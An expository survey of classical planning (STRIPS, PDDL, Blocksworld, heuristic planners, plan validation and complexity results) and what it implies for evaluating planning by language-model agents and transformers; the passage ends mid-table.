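# What classical planning research shows about planning by language-model agents

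## Planning problems, planners and plan checking

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to find a sequence of actions leading from a present situation to a goal. The program is given a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. In classical planning, the simplest and most studied form, the description of the starting situation is complete and every action has one predictable effect. Research began in the 1960s with work on a robot. Since then the field has produced a standard language for describing problems, large collections of test problems, a recurring competition, and tools that automatically check proposed plans.

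Since 2022 researchers have used the same planning problems and plan checkers to test large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. The early models failed almost completely. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that the best models solved about as many problems as planners that had won the planning competition. Language models now also run as agents that carry out long jobs on computers, so how well they plan affects how much they could do without supervision.

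### States, actions and goals

Planning problems are usually written in a form that goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 as part of the work on the robot Shakey. A technical note from the year before, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), described the difficulty they wanted to avoid. A program that reasons about actions purely by logical proof needs explicit statements of everything an action leaves unchanged. After every move the robot makes, the program may have to prove again that the boxes in the room are still where they were. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS avoided it by listing, for each action, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and assuming that all other facts stay the same.

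Modern definitions keep the convention. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, write an action *a* as three sets, pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*), and define the result of applying it in a state *s* as

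Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), provided that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*.

If *s* lacks any of the action's preconditions, the result is undefined. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact, where each action's preconditions hold in the state in which it is applied.

For a long time, different planners read different languages, which made them hard to compare (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The committee of the first planning competition therefore wrote a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Its manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998, *PDDL*) describes it as a notation for the "physics" of a problem. It records what is possible and contains no advice about which action to choose.

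A PDDL description has two parts. The *domain* defines the types of objects, the facts that can be true and the possible actions. The *task* specifies particular objects, an initial state and a goal. The same domain can be used for any number of tasks. A *classical planner* accepts any domain and task written in the parts of PDDL it supports, including ones its programmers never saw.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld: a table, some blocks, and a robot arm that holds one block at a time. The competition version from 2000, *4 Op-blocks world*, has four actions. The arm can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. Here is the last of these in PDDL, with the variables renamed for readability:

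```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?below))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (clear ?below)
               (not (on ?top ?below))
               (not (clear ?top)) (not (handempty))))
```

The words with question marks stand for any two blocks. The arm must be empty, and the upper block must have nothing on it and sit on the lower one. Afterwards the arm holds the upper block and the lower one is clear. The lines with "not" mark the facts that the action makes false, as the old delete list did.

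### A task with three blocks

Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The goal consists of two facts, on(A, B) and on(B, C). It doesn't need to say that C is on the table, because the rules of the domain already force C to be there, as UMBC's *Classic Blocks World* notes for the same goal.

The lecture notes *Blocks World* trace the obvious approach, which is to achieve one goal and then the other. It takes ten actions, several of which only undo others. To get A onto B, the arm takes C off A, puts C on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. To get B onto C, the arm must then take A off B and put it down, which undoes the first goal. Once B is on C, the arm needs two more actions to return A to B.

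Starting with the other goal is no better. The arm can put B on C at once, but this makes a tower with A at the bottom, which the arm must take apart to free A.

This little task carries the name of Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s, when many planners did work through their goals one at a time. A good plan has to interleave the two goals. It begins on the first by clearing A, turns to the second, and then comes back to finish the first:

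| Action | Positions afterwards | Clear blocks | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; A and B on the table | B, C | empty |
| 1. unstack(C, A) | A and B on the table | A, B | holds C |
| 2. put-down(C) | A, B and C on the table | A, B, C | empty |
| 3. pick-up(B) | A and C on the table | A, C | holds B |
| 4. stack(B, C) | B on C; A and C on the table | A, B | empty |
| 5. pick-up(A) | B on C; C on the table | B | holds A |
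| 6. stack(A, B) | A on B; B on C; C on the table | A | empty |

No plan can have fewer than six actions, because each of the three blocks has to move at least once, and each move takes one action to grasp the block and one to release it.

### How a modern planner works

A planner could solve this task by searching every state, since three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements (not counting states where the arm holds one). Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million, so planners need a way to decide where to look first. The most popular approach today is heuristic search. The planner starts at the initial state, generates the states that each possible action would lead to, and estimates how far each is from the goal. It continues from the most promising state and keeps the others on a list in case that choice turns out badly. The estimate is called the *heuristic*, and the planner computes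 it automatically from the PDDL description.

FF, the planner Hoffmann and Nebel describe, was the most successful automatic system at the 2000 competition. It estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the task, in which every delete list is empty and so actions never undo anything. A block stays clear even after another block lands on it, and the arm counts as empty even while it is holding something. Finding the shortest plan for this relaxed task is still hard, but FF can find some plan quickly, and it uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate.

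In the three-block task, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions: unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), stack(A, B), pick-up(B), stack(B, C). It doesn't include putting C down, because the arm still counts as empty after picking C up. The estimate is therefore 5, one less than the true distance of 6.

The same small task also shows how such an estimate can mislead. Only two actions are possible at the start. Taking C off A is the right choice, but it leaves the estimate at 5. Picking up B raises the true distance to 7 but lowers the estimate to 4, because in the relaxed task B can sit on C without blocking it. A search that always continues from the lowest estimate will therefore pick up B first and stack it on C, which is still on A. The only possible action is then to take B off again, so the search returns to the state still on its list, in which C has been taken off A, and solves the task from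 there.

Many planners add a second guide. A *landmark* is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a task. In the example, clear(A) is a landmark because A can't be lifted while C is on it. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, showed how to find many landmarks automatically and put them in a sensible order. Their standard illustration is that on(B, C) should come before on(A, B), because otherwise A has to be taken off again. Their method also orders intermediate facts. In a task with this structure, it puts clearing the bottom block before stacking anything on the block above it. Here clear(A) comes before on(B, C), which is the step the relaxed plan got wrong.

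Hoffmann and colleagues tried the technique in eight domains as a control loop around existing planners. It made two versions of the planner FF consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and helped another planner, LPG, in about half of the domains. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

Two systems built on these ideas appear throughout the research on language models. One of them, Fast Downward, won the classical track of the 2004 competition. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes it in full. The planner first rewrites the task in a more compact form. In Helmert's delivery example, a parcel can be at seven places or inside four vehicles, and Fast Downward replaces these eleven facts with one variable that has eleven values. This makes dependencies easier to see: parcels need vehicles to move, while vehicles can move on their own. The planner's original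 heuristic used that structure and, unlike FF's, did not ignore deletes. Fast Downward has since become a common platform with many interchangeable search methods and heuristics, and Katz and colleagues call it the most popular planning system.

LAMA is one of its descendants and won the satisficing track, in which any valid plan counts, in 2008. Richter and Westphal (2014) explain in *The LAMA Planner* that it keeps separate lists of states for two heuristics, a variant of FF's and one that uses landmarks, and switches between them so that one can help where the other is misleading. LAMA first looks for any plan as fast as possible. It then searches repeatedly for lower-cost plans, ranking states by *w* · *h* + *g*, where *g* is the cost so far, *h* is the estimated cost still to come, and *w* is a weight that shrinks each round to shift the priority from speed to lower plan cost.

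When Richter and Westphal switched LAMA's components on and off, landmarks helped moderately where all actions cost the same and substantially where costs differed. But the planner solved fewer tasks when the FF heuristic took costs into account. Language models are still often compared with LAMA.

### Checking and scoring plans

Checking a plan takes almost no search, even when finding one takes a great deal. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state, tests whether the first action's preconditions hold, updates the facts, and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the resulting state satisfies the goal. A plan for the three-block task that begins with pick-up(A) fails at the first step because A is not clear. If a plan stops once A is on B, every action passes, but the final state does not satisfy the goal.

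Most researchers check plans with VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox first developed to support the third planning competition (*VAL*). Automatic checking became possible once the competition had fixed the exact meaning of its language, and with it what counts as a valid plan (Howey and Long 2003, *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*).

VAL would accept both the ten-action sequence for the three blocks and the six-action plan. In *satisficing planning*, any valid plan is acceptable, although lower-cost plans are better. *Optimal planning* requires a plan with the lowest total cost, which is a shortest plan if all actions cost the same. Optimality is much harder to verify than validity, because the checker would have to rule out every lower-cost plan. Competition organisers therefore rely largely on the mathematical guarantees of the planners in the optimal track, and they disqualify any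 planner found to have returned a suboptimal plan.

That contest is the International Planning Competition, or IPC. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, in *Planner Museum*, describe it as a standard platform on which planners have competed on equal terms since 1998. Teams submit their programs, and the organisers run them on tasks the teams have not seen, with the same hardware, time limits and memory limits. Separate tracks cover optimal planning, satisficing planning and agile planning, where only speed matters. Newer tracks cover extended kinds of problem, such as the 2026 track for tasks with numerical quantities.

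The most common score is *coverage*, the number of tasks for which a planner finds a valid plan within the limits. Coverage doesn't measure plan quality, so satisficing tracks often score each plan by dividing the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the plan found. The ten-action sequence would score 6/10, or 0.6, on this measure, but would count as a full point towards coverage.

A planner is *sound* if it returns only valid plans, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, though in practice a complete planner may run out of time or memory first. A language model that writes out a plan as text is neither, because nothing in the way it produces text ensures that each action is allowed or that it will find a plan at all. Corrêa and colleagues check every answer with the validator VAL and discard the plans that fail. This makes the model and validator together sound but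 not complete, because the validator cannot supply a plan that the model has not found.

### From blocks to agents on a computer

The clarity of classical planning depends on strong assumptions, which Katz and colleagues list. The planner knows the initial state and can observe everything, and each action always has its one stated effect. Actions take no time, the goal is a fixed condition on the final state, and the plan has a finite length. Other branches of planning drop some of these assumptions, for instance by allowing actions that have random outcomes or take time.

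Several assumptions of classical planning usually fail at once for a *language-model agent*, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. The loop continues until the job is finished or someone stops it. An agent that has to repair a fault in a company's website starts without a full description of the initial state, because it has yet to read most of the files and may have no access to some of the servers. An installation that worked yesterday may fail today, colleagues may be editing the same code, and the person who asked for the repair may change the request halfway through. The agent also receives no list of its possible actions with their preconditions and effects.

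Some researchers conclude that classical standards are the wrong measure for language-model agents. Katz and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they answer that a task without a clear definition of success falls outside planning research until someone supplies one, and that the right step is to find a well-defined version of the task. This is sound advice on measurement, but it is less useful for predicting how an agent will do on the undefined version, which is the one it will meet at work. A classical test isolates one part of that work, ordering actions that interfere with each other, and supplies everything else. A model that cannot order a few such actions when given all the facts is unlikely to do better when it must also discover the facts. However, success on a blocks problem does not show how well the model would discover facts for itself.

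The kind of model also matters. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. It can write out the states one by one, much as in the table above, and abandon a false start before giving its plan. These chains can be very long. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 65,536 tokens (fragments of words) it was allowed on some tasks.

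A model may fail a planning test because of the problem, the model or the test. Finding the shortest plan for several hundred blocks may be too hard for any program. An answer to the three-block task that begins with pick-up(A) suggests a fault in the model, which has failed to track which block is on which. A model may also fail because the examiners replaced the ordinary words in the task with misleading ones or cut its answer off too early.

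Whether a failure comes from the problem, the model or the test matters to anyone judging how much an autonomous agent could do. A truly hard problem will still take a lot of computation with a better model or an added planner, so that limit applies to agents too. A weakness of the model alone may disappear once the agent can call Fast Downward, a planner that anyone can download. If the test caused the failure, the estimate of the agent's ability is too low. The estimate can also be too high, because a model scores better on problems whose solutions were in its training data than it could on new ones.

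## How hard planning is in theory, and which test problems are easy

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, helps identify planning tasks that are too hard for any program to solve in a reasonable time. Theorists call a problem *polynomial*, and treat it as easy, if some program can solve every instance of size *n* in a number of steps below a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Doubling the size multiplies a limit of *n*³ by eight. If the number of steps instead grows like 2ⁿ, adding a single item doubles it.

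### Planning in general

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Bylander made the usual assumption that no such method exists, though nobody had proved it.

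One half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. A task with *n* facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a plan with 2ⁿ steps or more must pass through some state twice. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan, so a solvable task always has a plan of fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That plan may still be far too long to store, but a program can establish that it exists without storing it. The program picks a possible halfway state and checks whether half the steps are enough to reach it from the start, and the other half to get from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way until only single actions remain. If a halfway state fails, the program reuses the same memory to try the next one. About *n* rounds of halving reduce 2ⁿ steps to one, and each round needs room for only a few states.

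The three-block task has 16 possible facts in PDDL. This method would need about a hundred bytes of memory for it and, in the worst case, around 10⁸² checks. A simple search immediately covers the task's 22 reachable states, so nobody would use this method here. The method serves only to prove the limit on memory.

The other half of the proof shows that a planning task can simulate any computation that runs in limited memory. Bylander started with a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time according to a fixed table of rules. He translated it into a planning task whose facts record the symbol in each square, the position of the machine's head and its internal state. Three actions carry out one step of the machine: the first gathers the current situation into a single fact, the second changes the symbol, and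 the third moves the head. The goal is a fact that becomes true when the machine accepts its input. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a planner that was always fast could quickly solve any problem in PSPACE.

None of these actions has more than two preconditions or two effects, so restricting a domain to simple actions does not make planning easy. Bylander notes that planning can be done in polynomial time if actions only add facts and no precondition requires a fact to be false. This is why it is practical for the planner FF to solve its relaxed task, in which actions never delete facts, for every state it evaluates.

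PDDL makes planning harder still because it describes actions and facts with variables, so a short description can stand for an enormous number of facts. In a task with 20 objects, a single relation that takes ten objects gives 20¹⁰ possible facts, or about ten trillion. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete when the domain is part of the input. The memory needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the description. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time program can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, so in this case the difficulty does not depend on an unproved assumption.

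Fixing the domain also fixes the number of variables in each fact and action. With that number fixed, Erol and colleagues found that the problem is never harder than PSPACE, although some domains are that hard. Blocksworld facts mention at most two blocks, so a task with *n* blocks has (*n* + 1)² possible facts. That makes 16 facts for three blocks and 228,484 for 477, which a computer can still list easily.

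### Any plan and the shortest plan in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is far easier than planning in general. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that any Blocksworld task can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. A procedure like this, which solves every task in a domain without search, is called a *generalised policy*.

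The policy's plans have at most 4(*n* − 1) actions. In the first stage, each block that stands on another needs two actions, unstack and put-down. At least one block is on the table, so this stage takes at most 2(*n* − 1) actions. In the second stage, each block that belongs on another needs a pick-up and a stack. The bottom block of a tower stays where it is, so this stage also takes at most 2(*n* − 1) actions. For the three-block task the limit is 8, but the policy needs only 6 because only one block has to come down, and its plan happens to be the shortest possible.

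The largest problem in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues has 477 blocks, for which the limit is 1,904 actions. Even in a plan that long, each action follows from a simple rule. Google's Gemini often used the two-stage strategy in those tests, as its written reasoning shows.

But finding a shortest plan is *NP-hard*, as Gupta and Nau proved. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a fast way to find them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is one that is also in NP. Theorists generally assume that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

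The difficulty comes from blocks that are in each other's way. Suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. Neither can move to its place until the other has left, which Gupta and Nau call a *deadlock*. One of them has to wait on the table, which adds a move. With a single deadlock, the choice is simple. But in a large task with many overlapping deadlocks, putting one block on the table may resolve several at once, and choosing the fewest blocks to put there is as hard as an NP-complete problem about breaking all the loops in a network.

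Gupta and Nau showed that in Blocksworld tasks without deadlocks, a simple procedure finds a shortest plan in about *n*³ steps. The three-block task from the 1970s is one of these. It became famous because achieving one goal can undo another, which many researchers wrongly thought was what made Blocksworld hard. In tasks with deadlocks, the procedure's plans are at most twice as long as necessary. If the rules are changed to limit the room on the table and give blocks different sizes, as in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

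### The eight competition domains

Corrêa and colleagues use eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition in their tests. Researchers had established the complexity of most of these domains long before anyone gave them to a language model.

Two of the eight involve transport. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) analyses a family of such problems. If vehicles never run out of fuel, a planner can find a plan by checking that usable roads connect each parcel with its destination and then delivering the parcels. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even with a single vehicle, because the planner has to choose the best route through many stops. These results cover Transport, whose tasks have no fuel limits, and Miconic, in which the vehicle is a lift. But in a more elaborate lift domain, where some passengers have access to only certain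 floors and others need an attendant, finding any plan at all is NP-hard.

*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) covers Rovers, a test problem in which vehicles on another planet collect samples and send back data. Working through the goals one at a time yields a plan in polynomial time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten a number of nuts. Each spanner on the path works only once, and he can't go back for any he leaves behind, so if he leaves too many, he can't finish the task. He can avoid this by picking up the spanners he passes. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, proved that a rule of this kind breaks the task into very small pieces. Even the shortest plan is easy to find, because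 the man walks the path once and needs two actions for each nut, one to pick up a spanner and one to use it.

Sokoban is the exception. The player pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) constructs levels that simulate a Turing machine with a finite tape and can be solved only if the machine accepts its input.

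| Domain | What the plan must do | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks into given towers | Polynomial | NP-hard | Gupta and Nau |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | No hardness result found | None found | – |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with several robots | No hardness result found | None found | – |
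| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | Polynomial | NP-hard | Helmert (2001) |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images and transmit the data | Polynomial | NP-hard | Helmert (2006) |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to goal squares | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Culberson |
| Spanner | Collect single-use spanners and tighten nuts | Polynomial | Polynomial, by the count above | Drexler and colleagues |
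| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | Polynomial | NP-hard | Helmert (2001) |

The shortest-plan entry for Sokoban follows from Culberson's result. A method that can decide whether a level has a solution within a given number of moves can also decide whether it has any solution, if that number is set high enough.

Childsnack also looks easy, since a cook who makes the allergic children's sandwiches first, before suitable ingredients run out, should not get stuck. Floortile is less clear, because robots cannot cross tiles they have painted and may shut themselves out of part of the floor. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, so the column for any plan is the relevant one for their tests. In that column, at least five of the eight domains are easy in theory and only Sokoban is known to be hard.

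Other competitions have also used easy domains. Helmert (2006) lists six from the third competition. In five of them, including Rovers, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time by achieving the goals one after another. In the sixth, based on the card game FreeCell, finding any plan is NP-complete.

### Why planners succeed despite the worst case

A classical planner does not have these algorithms built in, and by Bylander's result it could take exponential time. Planners often succeed quickly because the tasks have structure, which researchers have described in several ways.

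One measure is *width*, which Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced in 2012. It is based on a search that works outwards from the initial state and discards any state that contains nothing new. In the strictest version, the search keeps a state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state contained. In the next version, a new pair of facts is enough, in the one after that a new set of three, and so on. The width of a task is roughly the smallest set size that lets the search reach the goal. With 1,000 possible facts, the strictest version keeps at most 1,000 states and the version with pairs at most about half a million, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ones.

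A task with many goals can have a large width. But if the planner tackles the goals one at a time, the width of each subproblem is often small, as *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) recounts. Where the stated goals make bad subgoals, a person can supply better ones. In Spanner, for example, a planner that aims straight for the first nut will leave spanners behind. The rule that Drexler and colleagues analysed counts picking up a spanner as progress, as well as tightening a nut. The nearest subgoal is then always to pick up the spanner where the man is standing, which takes one action, and each subproblem has width 1.

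We can also describe a problem's structure as a landscape of states, where each state's height is the planner's estimate of its distance to the goal. The planner tries to walk downhill and gets stuck where no neighbouring state looks better. It cannot recover if it enters a dead end, a state from which no plan leads to the goal. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) attributed the rapid progress of planners between 1998 and 2004 to estimates that ignore deletes, and examined the landscapes these estimates produce in the competition domains. Picking up B first in the three-block task is a harmless mistake, because the search can still recover from it.

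According to Helmert's 2001 analysis of the 1998 and 2000 competition domains, planners that kept moving to states that looked closer to the goal ran into dead ends they did not detect in exactly those domains where finding any plan is NP-hard. In the elaborate lift domain, for example, the lift may take in a passenger whose access rights then prevent it from going where it needs to.

A good estimate can remove many of the traps. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate estimate for each of ten competition domains, including all eight in the table. Its first attempt for Blocksworld counted two actions for each misplaced block and added a penalty for certain deadlocks. The estimate for the exchange of two blocks described above was 4, because the penalty did not apply to that deadlock while the arm was empty.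 After either possible first action the estimate rose to 5, so a planner that only moves to states with lower estimates would have stopped at the start. The final version checks for circles of blocks in each other's way from the beginning. Its estimate starts at 6, the true distance, and then drops to 5.

Pereira and colleagues then tested the new estimates on 900 tasks with *hill climbing*, which repeatedly moves to a neighbouring state that looks better and never goes back. It solved 623 tasks on average with these estimates but only 30 with FF's general-purpose estimate, which suggests that search guided by FF's estimate still has many places to get stuck in large tasks. Over three rounds of all 900 tasks, only one run with the new estimates ended in a trap, in Floortile, and the others found a plan or ran out of time.

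No run got stuck, even in Sokoban, but this doesn't contradict Culberson's theorem. Two thirds of the Sokoban runs reached the five-minute limit without a plan. The estimates are also Python programs of any complexity, so the hard computation may move from the search into calculating the estimate.

A domain can also be easy in theory but hard for planners in practice. Helmert's 2006 paper gives a short greedy procedure that always finds a shortest plan in polynomial time for a domain about restoring a damaged power network. The domain was still very challenging for the best planners of the time, since a polynomial algorithm is little help to a planner that can't discover it.

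### What complexity results imply for language models

Planning is PSPACE-complete, but this doesn't show that language models cannot plan, because the same result applies to Fast Downward and to human beings, and both can plan. Bylander made this point at the start of his paper, writing that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations and that robots presumably don't either. He called his results discouraging for general-purpose planning, but accepted that a program might solve most tasks efficiently without solving all of them. FF and its successors later achieved much of this.

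PSPACE-completeness also cannot explain failures on easy domains. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests for language models, contains Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, and the two-stage policy solves any of these tasks in at most 16 actions. When a model fails on one, the cause must be the model or the test.

Complexity results also concern the worst case as tasks grow without limit, so they imply very little about a given set of small tasks. A Sokoban level with one box on a board of *s* squares has fewer than *s*² positions, and a program can search them all. Sokoban becomes hard as the number of boxes grows, but the levels Corrêa and colleagues used have between 1 and 78 boxes, so some of them are surely easy.

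No program, including a language model, can solve every PDDL task in polynomial time, however it is trained and whatever tools it calls. An agent that hands its task to Fast Downward may solve much larger tasks, but at some size the planner will also run out of time or memory.

Some plans are also too long to write down. Helmert showed that in a domain about moving aircraft around an airport, the shortest plans can double in length with each small addition to the task. After twenty doublings, a one-action plan would have more than a million actions. By comparison, the 1,904 actions for 477 blocks would take perhaps 20,000 tokens at ten tokens each, well within the 65,536 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had for its reasoning.

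Requiring a shortest plan turns Blocksworld, Miconic, Rovers and Transport from easy problems into NP-hard ones. A model that fails to find a shortest plan for several hundred blocks may still be a competent planner, and the fair comparison is with an optimal planner on the same tasks.

The theory also helps to interpret successes. Under standard assumptions, hard domains have no generalised policy that runs in polynomial time, so a model cannot have learned a fast method for all Sokoban levels from its training data. If it solves large and difficult levels, it must be doing something like search. Good results in Blocksworld or Spanner are weaker evidence of search, since a model could get them by following a method it has read. Katz and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about planning as a whole from domains that a simple policy solves.

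Following a recipe for 1,904 actions without a mistake is still an achievement, and language models may have a built-in limit on their ability to do it. Any proof of such a limit would have to rely on properties of the transformer, the type of neural network they use, because the complexity of planning is the same for every kind of program.

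## What a transformer can compute and learn about plans

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses *attention* to give every position a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, then does a small calculation at each position separately. After the last layer, the network outputs one token.

### One pass through the network

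A transformer processes all positions in its input at the same time, so a longer input gets more total computation but no more rounds of it. A network with eight layers performs eight rounds whether the plan it reads has six actions or six thousand. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that theorists therefore compare transformers with circuits of fixed depth. The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take a majority vote among its inputs. A transformer that answers immediately, without generating intermediate steps, cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰.

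Some tasks seem to need more rounds as they grow. Suppose five boxes each hold a ball, and each instruction in a long list swaps the contents of two boxes. A person can find where the red ball ends up by following the list from the top. Theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can find the ball's final position for lists of every length, though this depends on an unproved conjecture.

Ordinary plans are easier to check, because a STRIPS action lists everything it changes. For example, unstack(C, A) always makes clear(A) true. Whether A is clear at some later point depends only on the latest action that affected this fact, and a network can look this up for every fact and every action at once. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) presents a single-layer network that works this way. With the right weights, it recognises exactly those sequences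 in which every action is allowed.

The swaps are different because their effects depend on what the boxes contain, so a checker can't tell from the action alone which facts will change. PDDL can describe the swaps with *conditional effects*, such as "if the red ball is in box 1, it is in box 2 afterwards".

### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate text, or a *chain of thought*, runs the whole network again for every token and can read everything it has already written. In the example with the balls, it can write down the contents of all five boxes after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction.

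Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(*t*) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens on an input of length *n*, and TIME(*t*) the set that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. They proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

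The left half holds because a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. The right half holds because an ordinary program can run the transformer, processing all earlier tokens for each new one. If *t* is polynomial in *n*, so is *t*² + *n*², and transformers can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-time programs can. A number of tokens proportional to *n* is enough to follow the swaps, but a number that grows only logarithmically with *n* adds very little.

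The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. For the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised kind of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest, let each position attend only to earlier positions, and slightly generalise how real transformers rescale their numbers. The right half doesn't need these three changes.

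Checking a STRIPS plan takes polynomial time, so some transformer can check any such plan by writing out the states one after another. By the same argument, some transformer can find plans in domains where finding one takes polynomial time, such as Blocksworld and Transport. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no transformer can solve every Sokoban level, or find every shortest plan in Blocksworld, with polynomially many tokens.

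A polynomial number of tokens may still be far too many. A method that uses *n*³ tokens for *n* blocks would need about 109 million for 477 blocks, far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed.

### Training and longer inputs

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable network exists. Their proof doesn't show that training will find it, or that a trained network will still work on inputs longer than its training examples (*length generalisation*).

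Experiments by Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that what a transformer can compute and what it learns can differ greatly. Their networks learned from 100,000 sequences of up to 50 actions in a Blocksworld with eight blocks, and had to predict whether each action was allowed. Two standard transformers, which differ in how they encode a token's position, got 99.4% and 99.8% of the training sequences entirely right, but only 23.7% and 36.3% of new sequences of up to 200 actions. A network with *stick-breaking attention* got 99.8% of the new sequences right. This kind of attention reduces the weight of a position whenever a later position also matches, so it picks out the most recent match. When Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained the one-layer design instead of setting its numbers by hand, it sometimes failed even on the training sequences.

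The standard transformers had still learned the rules of Blocksworld. Núñez-Molina and colleagues reconstructed the preconditions and effects of every action from the transformers' answers on short sequences, and a classical planner using these rules solved all the test tasks. The planner solved none with rules reconstructed from answers on long sequences. The networks evidently tracked the facts less accurately as the sequences grew. However, the long sequences also contained at most one forbidden action, while about half the actions in the training sequences were forbidden and left the state unchanged.

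*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of which tasks transformers can learn from short inputs and still solve on longer ones. For each length *n*, an idealised learner picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that answer correctly on every input up to length *n*/2. The measure of simplicity penalises extra layers, large numbers and attention between distant positions. If a single procedure of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length *n*. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from, and every wrong one eventually fails on some training input.

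To find out which tasks have such a procedure, researchers try to write it in C-RASP, a very small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare counts. An extended version can also look back a fixed number of places. The guarantee holds for any task that has a program in this language.

Two simple tasks have no such program. FlipFlop gives a series of commands that turn a switch on, turn it off or leave it alone, and asks whether the switch is on at the end. PARITY asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Both lie within TC⁰, so a transformer that answers at once isn't too weak for them in principle. But in experiments, networks trained on short examples tend to fail on long ones. Huang and colleagues proved the guarantee for tasks that have a program, but they did not prove that networks must fail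 on every task without one.

### Checking plans longer than those in training

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, applied this theory to planning. Their network reads an initial state, a plan and a goal and decides at once whether the plan is valid, after training only on shorter plans. Their predictions depend on what the actions of a domain can do:

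| Type of domain | What its actions can do | How a checker can tell whether a fact is true | Prediction for longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | It was true at the start, or some action added it | Success |
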